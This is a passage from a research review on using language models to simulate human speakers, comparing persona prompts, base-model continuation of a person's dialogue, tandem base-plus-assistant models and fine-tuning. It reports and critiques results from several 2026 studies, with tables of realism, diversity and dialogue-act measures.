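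Further training can also help if the goal is to imitate people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of this data, predicted people better than the original model did, even on new tasks ($d = 0.28$). Kang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models on dialogue is consistent with Binz and colleagues' main result.

### Long messages and displayed traits

Language models play even a simple character, such as a search user, badly. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) asked a strong language model to write the user's side of conversations with a search system. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real users. They were polite and fully formed, whereas real users left out what the earlier conversation had made clear. The model also often gave feedback or asked for clarification, as an assistant does, while real users narrowed their search.

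A classifier separated the model's messages from the real ones with an *AUC* of 0.88. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Models also tend to make their instructions obvious. *Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated teacher who begins with "As a teacher, I...". This is probably because instruction training rewards answers that visibly comply, while a real teacher has no instruction to comply with. Bao and colleagues measured the habit by giving a search program a persona description and checking how highly it ranked that persona's conversation among up to a thousand others. If the program finds simulated conversations more easily than human ones, the model is overdoing the traits.

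By this measure, several prompted models were close to the human level, and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the human conversations came from PERSONA-CHAT, where people also play a persona, so the result only shows that some models display their traits about as much as those people do. The models still wrote more, averaging 12.3 to 22.3 words per message, compared with 11.7 for the people.

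### What a better prompt can fix

A prompt can shorten a simulated user's messages more easily than it can make them realistic. When Zerhoudi and colleagues included real users' short messages in the prompt as examples, the average length fell to 12.3 words. A classifier still separated the simulated messages from real ones at an AUC of 0.94, no improvement on the original prompt. An automatic process that repeatedly revised the prompt reduced the average to 11.0 words, but the share of polite messages rose from 21% to 39%, compared with 12% for real users. No prompt brought the AUC much below 0.85.

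Shorter messages were not necessarily more to the point. The researchers measured the word overlap between a user's next query and a full statement of what the user needed. Real queries scored 0.56, the wordy simulator's queries scored 0.23, and queries from a prompt that demanded about twelve words and no pleasantries scored 0.19.

Changing the weights worked much better. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on real users' messages, and the AUC fell to 0.45. Three human annotators had spotted the original simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but they spotted this one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would be right about 15 times, so an annotator who is right only 4 times is almost certainly responding to some real difference, although the paper concludes that people could not tell the model from a real user. The fine-tuned model also used a narrower vocabulary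 than people do.

The difference matters to anyone who uses simulated people to test a search system. In the harder of two test collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the wordy prompted simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned model's queries. A developer relying on the prompted simulator would have missed most of these failures. All these results are limited because the organisers of a search benchmark wrote the "real" messages, and because the fine-tuned model imitates search users in general, not one target speaker.

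Prompts for style work better when they specify behaviour instead of character. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for each of eight invented customers. The first described the customer with adjectives, such as "hesitant" and "apologetic" for an anxious one. The second set levels for features of the writing, such as frequent hedging, many questions and medium-length messages, and added rules against behaving like an assistant.

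The score measures whether customers with a higher setting for a feature used it more, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The second kind of prompt raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.15 to 0.57 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.24 to 0.63. Scores for three Gemini configurations and the related Gemma 4 31B barely changed. The largest gains were in features that assistants avoid, such as "lol" and words in capitals. Politeness hardly changed because the models were already polite.

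In a further test with GPT-5-mini, removing the rules against assistant behaviour lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 for adjectives. However, these scores measure compliance with the prompt, and the study did not compare the simulated customers with real ones. Some of the compliance was mechanical, with politeness reduced to a repeated "Thank you so much!" and hesitation to an "um" at the start of a sentence. Some customers, such as the chatty one and the rambling one, were also much alike.

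*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) applied a similar idea to 743,010 invented personas. Each has a background and a separate description of how the person types, with settings for capitals, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations and typing errors, and an example message. A model then rewrites an existing chatbot request in that person's style. *PersonaFactory* compared its persona format with others on 800 requests, using a model as judge.

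| Persona format | Words in the persona | Style adopted | Request preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short description, no writing style | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Profile with some writing style | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| *PersonaFactory* | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

A sentence about someone's job and interests does almost nothing to make a model type like them. In a separate test, the judge preferred rewrites based on individual settings to rewrites based on a sentence or two about style, by 60% to 33%. Much of this advantage probably came from the extra detail. When Doan and colleagues gave both formats the same content at the same length, the formats did equally well on style, although the individual settings preserved the request more often.

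Some habits remained hard to change. The model almost always followed instructions about emoji, but it followed instructions about capitals and punctuation only moderately well. It lengthened messages for people who write long ones but barely shortened them for people who write short ones. It also overdid casual writing, so Doan and colleagues recommend allowing each message at most two casual markers, such as slang, greetings or emoji. A trained classifier could still tell the rewrites from the real messages. The method risks stereotyping because the generator derives typing habits from details such as age and education.

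A researcher simulating a real speaker could take the settings from that person's old messages. Marta's prompt could then say that she never uses capitals and rarely writes more than ten words. But the researcher could also put her messages directly into the model's input.

### Does a persona that works in one model work in another?

A researcher who has found a good persona prompt may want to reuse it with a newer model or in different words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied what happens to the effect of single traits. They asked models questions with two possible answers, A and B, and changed one trait at a time. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two versions of the persona and $q$ is the question, the effect of the trait is

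$$d = \ln\frac{p(A \mid q, P_1)}{p(B \mid q, P_1)} - \ln\frac{p(A \mid q, P_2)}{p(B \mid q, P_2)}$$

Suppose a model picks the risky option A with probability 0.8 when the persona likes risk and 0.5 when the persona is cautious. The effect is $\ln 4 - \ln 1$, or about 1.39. If the trait made no difference, the effect would be 0.

The study examined 57 traits in seven open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in a further-trained version of each. The effect of this training varied by trait. In OLMo-3, the first stage strengthened the trait's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of trait and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

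Zhou and colleagues then used the pattern of changes in one model to predict another model's trait effects after training. In 40 of 42 attempts, this pattern did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model. A more flexible method removed the significant losses but produced no significant gain. Rewording the prompt also made old measurements less useful. In all six pairs tested, relearning the pattern worked better than rescaling the old one. Changing only the worked examples or the country mentioned often did little harm.

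A trait also has much less effect when it is part of a long personal profile. In the base models, it kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. If Marta's prompt grows from one line to two pages, her dislike of risk may stop influencing her answers. These results come from forced choices by small models, so the figures don't carry over directly to dialogue or to larger systems. They are still a good reason to retest a persona prompt after changing the model or the wording.

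A role-play prompt can strongly change a model's answers without making them accurate. On survey questions with known human answers, the models got the direction of differences between groups right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. Binz and colleagues found even less benefit when predicting individuals. They told models a participant's true age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnosis and questionnaire results on record. Predictions of that person's responses hardly changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 in both base and instruction-tuned models.

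### Drifting back

A persona prompt normally appears once, at the start of a conversation that keeps growing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted from their assigned personas within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews further studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations went on and eventually returned to their default way of responding. One proposed cause is that the network gives the original instruction less weight as more text follows it.

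*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the simulated person the same questions before the conversation and again at turn $t$. With $E$ as the embedding of an answer,

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}), E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer and $A^{(t)}$ the later one. An unchanged answer scores 0. This works well for facts, such as Marta suddenly becoming a nurse. It is likely to be less sensitive to a change of voice, because "drive a bus. leeds" and "I work as a bus driver in Leeds!" have nearly the same meaning.

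A model can have the facts about a persona without speaking in its voice. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines AI agents whose persona had lost its privileged place in the system instructions but was still present in the conversation. An agent could fail to speak as the persona even though the persona was still represented there. A simulator in this state might have every detail of Marta's allotment in its input and still answer as somebody helping her with it.

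Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for the opposite movement, from the assistant towards other characters. They found it mainly in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, while coding and writing tasks kept models close to the assistant. The latest user message predicted how close a model was to the assistant far better than it predicted how much the model had moved since the previous turn. They did not test models playing the human, but if the same pattern holds there, a simulated customer with a practical problem would be especially likely to sound like an assistant.

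### The case for prompting

For many purposes, prompting is still the most practical way to simulate people. An invented persona needs no personal data, and even a description of the real Marta reveals less about her than an archive of her posts. Prompting is also fast and can produce dialogues without recruiting anyone. Tamoyan and colleagues' four models took between about 3 and 18 hours to produce theirs.

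A prompt also lets the researcher control what happens. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles a disputed refund can give the simulated customer that goal, whereas a real customer's old messages may never mention refunds. Prompting also works with models whose weights are not public, such as Claude Opus 5. But more capable models are not necessarily better at role-play. In Konnelly and colleagues' tests, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved more than Opus 5 at making its customers distinguishable.

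For some tasks, the voice matters little. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a prompted model to judge search results and rank twelve search systems. The agreement between its rankings and those based on human assessments was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 in three successive years of the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a check on the first year's systems, removing the persona did not make the results worse. The model only had to recognise a relevant passage, which an assistant does well without a persona.

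## What changes when the model continues a sample of the person's own dialogue?

When a base model continues a transcript of Marta's posts, what it writes for her depends on what the posts suggest about their author, because the prompt contains no instructions or persona description. Kang and colleagues argue that this produces more realistic speech than telling an assistant to play a role, and their September 2026 study is the main test of this claim.

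### A mixture of speakers

A base model's training text seldom states who is writing or in what mood, so to predict the next words well, the model has to take account of who the writer might be. Kang and colleagues express this by treating the next utterance $u$, given the conversation so far $c$, as a mixture over possible speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $z$ stands for everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as personality, beliefs, mood and goals. For each possible speaker, the formula multiplies the probability that this speaker would say $u$ by the probability that this speaker is the one talking, and the integral adds up the results. Producing a reply is like drawing a speaker at random from those who fit the conversation and letting that speaker answer. If the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many speakers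 fit and the replies vary widely. A sample of someone's dialogue rules out most of these speakers.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose one forum member in ten is terse and the rest write full sentences. The probability that a message is something like "same here. lost the lot" is 0.3 if a terse member wrote it and 0.02 if anyone else did. The model reads two such messages, one after the other.

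| Terse messages so far | Weight of the terse type | Weight of the other type | Probability that the speaker is terse | Probability that the next message is terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

Two messages are enough to show the model what type of speaker to simulate, without a description. But they do not distinguish Marta from the other terse members. To do that, the sample would have to include things the others would be unlikely to write.

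*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the principle with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single invented author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, including statements that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without labelling the authors. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the network's output fitted that type.

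Real models do this less reliably. In one of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 writes about a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet whose mother always made it for them as a child. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, claims only that base models behave as if they tracked the speaker's state, which doesn't require them to calculate $p(z \mid c)$ anywhere.

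According to Kang and colleagues, assistant training weakens the link between conversation and speaker. Developers want the same helpful voice whatever the user writes, so the personality in $z$ comes to depend little on $c$. There is evidence that the link partly survives. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain thing, with answers that suited a persona such as a narcissist. As the number of examples grew, the model's probability of answering the next question as the persona would rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Bayes's rule, the calculation behind the table above, predicts this S-shaped curve.

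Assistant training may therefore give some types of speaker a low starting probability rather than rule them out. If the terse type in the example began at 0.001 instead of 0.1, two messages would raise it only to 0.18, and a third would raise it to 0.77. Bigelow and colleagues also found that each further example counted for less than the one before. If two messages provided only 1.4 times the evidence of one, the 0.96 in the table would be 0.83. Their experiment used yes-or-no answers and instruction-tuned models, so a base model could pick up a speaker from ordinary dialogue at a quite different rate.

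### Five collections of conversations

Kang and colleagues took real conversations, stopped each one before a person's turn and had models write that turn.

| Collection | Who is talking | Turns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Two members of the forum site | 1,024 |
| WildChat | A person and ChatGPT | 1,024 |
| LMSYS-Chat | A person and a chatbot | 1,024 |
| MultiWOZ | A visitor to Cambridge and someone who finds and books things for them | 807 |
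| DialOp | Someone planning an outing and a helper | 306 |

Every model wrote eight replies for each turn, about 33,500 in all. The study names seven pairs of open models, each a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. The full results tables cover six pairs, with models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Both kinds of model received the transcript, and the assistants were also instructed to continue it naturally as the user. In MultiWOZ and DialOp, the input also listed what the person wanted, such as an expensive restaurant or a trip that suits children.

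The samples of the target speaker's words could be very short. In the WildChat example that Kang and colleagues print, the person has written five words before the model takes over: a greeting and a question about whether the chatbot is ChatGPT-4. That can suggest a casual chatbot user but is too little to identify a particular person.

### How human the replies were

These are the results for Reddit, with the base model first and the assistant second. A lower perplexity means the model assigned higher probability to people's real replies. MAUVE measures how closely the simulated replies as a whole resemble the real ones, with a maximum score of 1. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight replies to one message are really different.

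| Model pair | Perplexity on human replies | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 / 23.2 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 6.4 / 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 / 13.4 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 6.2 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 / 36.8 | 0.96 / 0.41 | 6.5 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 / 32.2 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 6.4 / 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 / 129.9 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 6.5 / 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 / 86.0 | 0.96 / 0.78 | 6.3 / 3.3 |

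Six pairs of base and assistant models were compared on five dialogue collections. In all thirty comparisons, the base model had lower perplexity on human replies and a higher Vendi score. It also had higher MAUVE in 28. The two exceptions were the Qwen2.5 pairs on MultiWOZ, where the assistants had slightly higher MAUVE (0.75 against 0.71 for the 14B pair).

The gap varies greatly between developers' assistants. The Mistral assistant stayed fairly close to its base model on Reddit, while the Qwen3 assistants assigned extremely high perplexity to human replies. The Qwen3 assistants were trained to write out their reasoning before answering, which may make them assign a low probability to any immediate reply. Their perplexities therefore probably exaggerate how badly they imitate people. Their MAUVE scores on Reddit are no worse than those of several other assistants.

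Even base models had lower MAUVE scores on the two collections of task-based conversations, with 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. Those collections are smaller, and MAUVE changes with sample size, so the lower scores may not mean the models were worse there. Sample size does not explain why the Llama base model scored only 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat, where the other base models scored at least 0.95.

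The base model did not always produce more varied wording. On WildChat, eight replies from the Mistral assistant shared less wording than eight from its base model (a Self-BLEU of 0.060 against 0.090). But the assistant's replies varied less in meaning (a Vendi score of 5.5 against 6.0) and, as a collection, were much less like real users' messages (a MAUVE of 0.62 against 0.97).

The results are less clear on Kang and colleagues' own test, which checks whether a model's perplexity is the same on human text as on its own. Base models mostly had higher perplexity on their own text. For the Mistral base model, the ratio of the two was 1.6 on Reddit, 2.2 on LMSYS-Chat and 2.5 on WildChat. The Mistral assistant was closer to parity on all three, and within 15% on LMSYS-Chat. Parity is only a weak test, but the ratios suggest that base models write more erratically than the people they imitate.

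### What the speakers do with their turns

A reply can sound human and still do something a person would not do at that point in a conversation. To check for this, Kang and colleagues compared *dialogue acts*, the functions that turns perform, such as informing, requesting, booking or thanking. They used a classifier to label each simulated turn in MultiWOZ, then compared how often each act, and each sequence of two or three acts, occurred in the human and simulated versions. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ.

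| Model | Single acts: base / assistant | Sequences of three: base / assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.198 / 0.265 | 0.346 / 0.407 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.181 / 0.195 | 0.330 / 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.168 / 0.107 | 0.325 / 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.175 / 0.119 | 0.325 / 0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.190 / 0.138 | 0.338 / 0.343 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.180 / 0.184 | 0.331 / 0.389 |

These results support base models much less than the results on wording do. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen2.5 assistants are an exception. The Qwen3-8B assistant also beat its base model on single acts, so base models did better on that measure in only three of the six pairs. On longer sequences they did better in four pairs, sometimes by very little. The classifier matched the human labels on 88.6% of real turns, so its mistakes could account for some of the smaller differences.

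The sequences also test less than they seem to, because the models replaced one turn at a time and the surrounding turns were real. A low divergence shows that a model can respond appropriately to a human conversation, but not that it could keep one going.

The clearest difference in behaviour comes from DialOp, where each traveller has a list of preferences that the helper doesn't know. In one conversation, the list had ten items, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The helper opened by asking how the traveller was, and the real traveller replied "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote almost the same thing. The assistant model, playing the traveller, instead said it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, preferably COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

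Kang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, mark every preference that a traveller expressed. Real travellers averaged 0.9 per utterance and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while assistants averaged 2.8 to 6.6. Some of this gap may come from the counting, since Kang and colleagues observe that assistants repeat the wording of the list, which inflates their counts, whereas base models paraphrase it. The example still shows a real difference in timing. A company that tested its travel chatbot on customers simulated by assistants would learn little about how well the chatbot draws out what people want, because these customers would state their preferences in their first message.

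### Tandem models

Base models sometimes write replies that don't fit the conversation at all. An assistant can often recognise such a reply even if it could not have written a good one. Kang and colleagues therefore combine a base model and an assistant in a *tandem model*, which works as follows.

1. The base model continues the transcript several times, producing a list of candidate utterances.
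2. The assistant reads the conversation and writes a short plan for the speaker's next turn. The plan covers what the speaker believes has happened, what they want and what they intend to do, such as asking a question or mildly disagreeing.
3. It scores every candidate from 1 to 10 against a list of criteria, with a one-sentence reason.
4. It copies the best candidate exactly, character for character.

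The assistant can't change the text in the last step, because its own voice would return if it did. In a simpler version, the assistant makes no plan and takes the first candidate on the list that meets all the criteria. On the Team Fortress thread, a tandem of Qwen3-14B and the Mistral base model chose a reply in which the player says they "started from pyro" and "just love spamming buttons".

Choosing from a list of candidate replies effectively removes nonsense. If a fifth of a base model's replies are nonsense and it writes eight, all eight will be nonsense only about three times in a million. But choosing this way can also remove real human oddities. Suppose 30% of people would answer a message curtly and the assistant always prefers a polite candidate. The assistant then picks a curt reply only if all eight candidates are curt, which happens about seven times in 100,000. Taking the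 first acceptable candidate avoids this, provided the criteria accept curt replies as readily as polite ones.

The scores for Qwen3-14B used in tandem with the Mistral base model are consistent with such a loss. Each cell gives the MAUVE score, then the Vendi score.

| Collection | Mistral base model alone | Tandem | Mistral assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 6.2 | 0.93, 5.4 | 0.90, 5.1 |
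| WildChat | 0.97, 6.0 | 0.97, 5.1 | 0.62, 5.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95, 6.2 | 0.94, 5.3 | 0.70, 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67, 5.1 | 0.87, 3.9 | 0.67, 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59, 6.4 | 0.57, 5.8 | 0.49, 4.8 |

The tandem model varied less than the base model on every collection, and less than the Mistral assistant on WildChat. On these figures, the claim in the study's abstract that tandem models have the best overall diversity is wrong. The abstract also claims the best overall accuracy, but those results were mixed. The tandem matched human dialogue acts better than any other model, with a divergence of 0.088 for single acts and 0.280 for sequences of three. It also raised MAUVE considerably on MultiWOZ. The variety it lost there probably included much that no real visitor would have written, so losing it was an improvement. On Reddit, MAUVE fell along with variety.

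The choice of base model also matters. When Qwen3-14B selected from candidates written by its own base model instead of Mistral's, MAUVE on MultiWOZ was 0.40, well below the 0.71 that the Qwen base model achieved alone. Kang and colleagues also had the Qwen3-14B assistant both write the candidates and choose among them. This setup had a MAUVE of 0.10 on MultiWOZ and the lowest Vendi score of any system on Reddit, at 3.1. Selection alone therefore does not produce human-sounding speech, and the candidates have to come from a base model.

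### Is it the sample or the model?

Kang and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same short samples of a person's dialogue. Their results show which type of model continues a conversation more like people do, but do not establish their claim that such samples can bind a model to that person. The experiments also do not show whether a sample works better than a description of the speaker, because no model received a description instead of a sample.

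A researcher could isolate the effect of the sample by giving the same base model Marta's posts in one run, a paragraph about her in another, and somebody else's posts in a third, then comparing the probability the model assigns to her real reply in each run. Kang and colleagues did not make this comparison, and their measures of realism and variety don't show whether a text resembles a particular person's writing.

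The base models and the assistants also differed in their prompts, since only the assistants received an instruction. An assistant given only the transcript might have done better or worse. Binz and colleagues found that base models kept their advantage in predicting people's choices in psychology experiments when the prompt format changed, which is some evidence that the prompt difference does not explain the result. The instruction asked only for a natural continuation and gave no guidance on length, spelling or tone, although more detailed prompts can bring some of an assistant's habits closer to people's. The study therefore shows that base models beat assistants given a minimal instruction, but a more careful prompt might narrow the gap.

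The abstract also criticises role-play prompts for stereotyping, which the study did not measure. That criticism relies on earlier work with backstories, and so does the suggestion that researchers can ask a simulated person for their demographics afterwards. The study also did no fine-tuning, so it does not show whether training on Marta's posts would work better than placing them in the input.

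All the conversations were in English, and the models were small by current standards. Larger base models for repeating the study are hard to find. Binz and colleagues point out that no large base models are available for the newest generations of Qwen, and the base model that best predicted people in their tests was the older Qwen2.5-72B. Kang notes that every assistant begins as a base model, so developers would only have to keep and share that earlier version.

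### Where base models fail

Base models can also lose track of what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues call this a decay of long-term intentions and suggest that it likely happens because most dialogue in the training text is short or spread out over time. A simulated Marta might start by asking how to save her lettuces from slugs and, twenty messages later, have forgotten the slugs and be chatting about roses. The tandem model's plan is meant to prevent this by restating her aim before each turn. The experiments could not show whether it does, because every model continued a real conversation for only one turn.

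Training text also records what people say rather than what they do. If you ask a simulated Marta what she will do about the slugs tomorrow, she will state an intention, and people often don't carry out their intentions. Kang and colleagues recommend setting the conversation at a later time and asking what she did, because accounts of past actions are usually more straightforward.

Base models have had no training to avoid abusive or dangerous text. This can be an advantage, for example when a researcher needs simulated members who break the rules to test a forum's moderation. When real people will read the output, Kang and colleagues suggest that the assistant in a tandem could reject harmful candidates, or that operators could apply the protections they already use for human posts.

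A base model also reflects whoever wrote its training text. If bus drivers in their late fifties rarely post about gardening, the mixture contains few such speakers, and Marta's sample will tend to shift the model towards people who post more. Kang and colleagues do not identify which groups the mixture under-represents.

### Knowing more than the speaker

Marta doesn't know everything about slugs that is in a model's training data. Kang and colleagues call this kind of human ignorance *nescience* and consider it one of the hardest things for both base models and assistants to simulate. Base models reproduce many typical mistakes and half-truths, but usually less often than people do.

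The problem is most serious in education, where trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the *competence paradox*. A model cannot unlearn a method of solving a problem, so the method still shapes its answers when it plays a beginner. The paper recommends specifying exactly which concepts and strategies the pupil has and which misconceptions cause the pupil's errors, then judging the simulator by whether it stays within those limits. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) adds that a simulated misconception should persist through the conversation. If the pupil drops a mistaken belief as soon as the teacher questions it, the teacher has nothing to practise on.

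Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. Each pupil had a profile of what it knew and which mistakes it should make. The researchers selected only conversations with at least one departure from the profile. The most common departure was knowing too much, which accounted for 36.5% of departures in a lesson on adding, 55.4% in one on identifying a mystery substance and 66.9% in one on subtraction. Less often, a pupil became aware of a misconception that its profile required it to keep.

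The researchers then took past failures and asked several models the teacher's question again, giving them different amounts of the earlier conversation. The figures below show how often GPT-5.3-chat, which simulated the original pupils in these two lessons, violated the profile again.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
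| The earlier conversation, quoted in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| The earlier conversation, with new answers from the model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Models violated the pupil's profile more often when there was more conversation, so a sample of a pupil's dialogue may not keep a model ignorant. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a longer exchange the model's tendency to answer the teacher correctly conflicts with its instruction to stay mistaken. Newer and more capable models generally violated the profile less often. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason slightly reduced violations on isolated questions but slightly increased them in conversation. These percentages come from questions on which the model had already failed, so they greatly overstate how often it fails in an ordinary lesson. The pupils' earlier words were also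 simulated, and all the models were assistants. Nobody has yet run the same test on a base model continuing a real pupil's dialogue.

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned to imitate a pupil with a particular misconception became worse at solving problems correctly, whereas a real pupil who subtracts wrongly can still do plenty of other sums. However much data the models had, they learned misconceptions only when the training examples showed the intermediate steps of the working.

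Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model as a remedy. Suppose a candidate reply has Marta recommend a parasitic worm by its Latin name. The assistant would estimate how likely someone with her background is to know the name, say 5%, and accept the reply with that probability. Otherwise, it would tell the base model to try again without using the name. Over many simulated Martas, the right share would then know the name. Within a single conversation, the system would also have to store the outcome, or Marta could fail to recognise the worm in one message and recommend it by name in the next. Telling a base model what not to mention is also difficult, because it has not been trained to follow instructions. Kang and colleagues are still developing the method and have not reported results.

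## What changes when a model is fine-tuned on one person's dialogue?

Two studies have fine-tuned models on the dialogue of real individuals, one using private chats and the other public meetings. Both found clear improvements over prompting, but much of the improvement may come from making the model less like an assistant rather than more like the particular person.

### From an archive to an adapter

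Each training example pairs a context with a target. If two members compared slug pellets and Marta answered "copper tape. waste of money", their posts are the context and her reply is the target.

How a developer divides the dialogue into training examples limits what the model can learn. *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) merged consecutive messages from the same person into one. Participants sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row, so merging them kept the models from learning how each person splits a thought across messages. Merrill and Srivastava kept at most 1,024 tokens of context, so their models could not refer back to anything said much earlier in a meeting.

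Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained models to rewrite text in one scientist's style and gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ln p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the context, $y$ is the person's text, $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights and $\phi$ for the adapter. This is the negative log-likelihood behind perplexity, added up over the target speaker's tokens only. The model reads the context but gets no reward for predicting it. If the loss covered the context too, Marta's adapter would spend much of its training learning to write like the other members.

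A LoRA adapter usually scales its update, so the model computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains that this leaves $r(d+k)$ numbers to train for a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, or 65,536 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8.

But a model contains many such matrices. If it has 200, the adapter has about 13 million adjustable numbers, while Marta's whole archive may contain only 20,000 words. The adapter could *overfit*, meaning it could memorize much of the archive, which would lower the training loss without making new replies any better.

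To detect overfitting, the developer sets some dialogue aside and measures the model's loss on it after each pass through the training data, then keeps the version with the lowest loss. In tests of personalised models, *Aplaud* (2026) found that increasing training from five passes to ten lowered accuracy from 0.786 to 0.769 on one dataset and from 0.654 to 0.643 on another.

The developer should set aside whole conversations for testing, because posts in the same thread quote and answer one another. Chakravorty faced a similar problem after making three machine paraphrases of each paragraph. All three had to go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a model could have seen the test answer during training.

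The final scores should be measured on a further set of conversations that was not used to decide when to stop training. Merrill and Srivastava trained for five passes and chose the version with the lowest perplexity on a held-out test set. If they computed their published perplexities on that same set, the figures are slightly too good.

### Ten people with two partners each

Lee and colleagues recruited ten people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, and asked them to chat with a stranger for 21 days, sending at least 50 messages a day. Each person had two partners. The ten resulting conversations average about 17,000 tokens, with about 450 turns per person.

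For each person, the researchers fine-tuned a model on one of two conversations with different partners and had it write that person's messages in the other. The test is demanding because a model that had learned only what the person discussed with the first partner would gain little. With and without fine-tuning, the prompt gave the person's name and asked the model to continue the conversation. The paper does not name the model.

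The researchers compared each simulated message with the real one. Other models labelled features such as emotion and whether the writer was reflecting on their own thoughts or feelings.

| Comparison with the real message | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Same label for reflecting or not | 62% | 77% |
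| Same label for asking a follow-up or checking understanding | 40% | 62% |
| Same sentiment | 53% | 59% |
| Same emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Difference in empathy (scale of 0 to 6) | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Difference in intimacy | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning changed the style of the messages but hardly changed their content. The small rise in similarity of meaning comes from one speaker, Elise, whose score went from 0.57 to 0.77. The other nine scores changed by at most 0.01.

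Lee and colleagues' data support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the fine-tuned models learned each speaker's unique style. In the conversations for which they list people's habits, nobody reflected in more than 14% of messages. A simulator that never reflected would therefore match the real person on this at least 86% of the time, but the fine-tuned models averaged 77%.

The results for follow-up questions are similar. Akib, one of the participants, asked a follow-up or checked his understanding in only 4% of his messages in the test conversation. The model matched him on whether to ask such a question 25% of the time before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards, but a model that never asked would have matched him 96% of the time. For Emi, Kevin and Paola, who asked such questions often, the match rate improved little or not at all, and Paola's fell from 59% to 52%.

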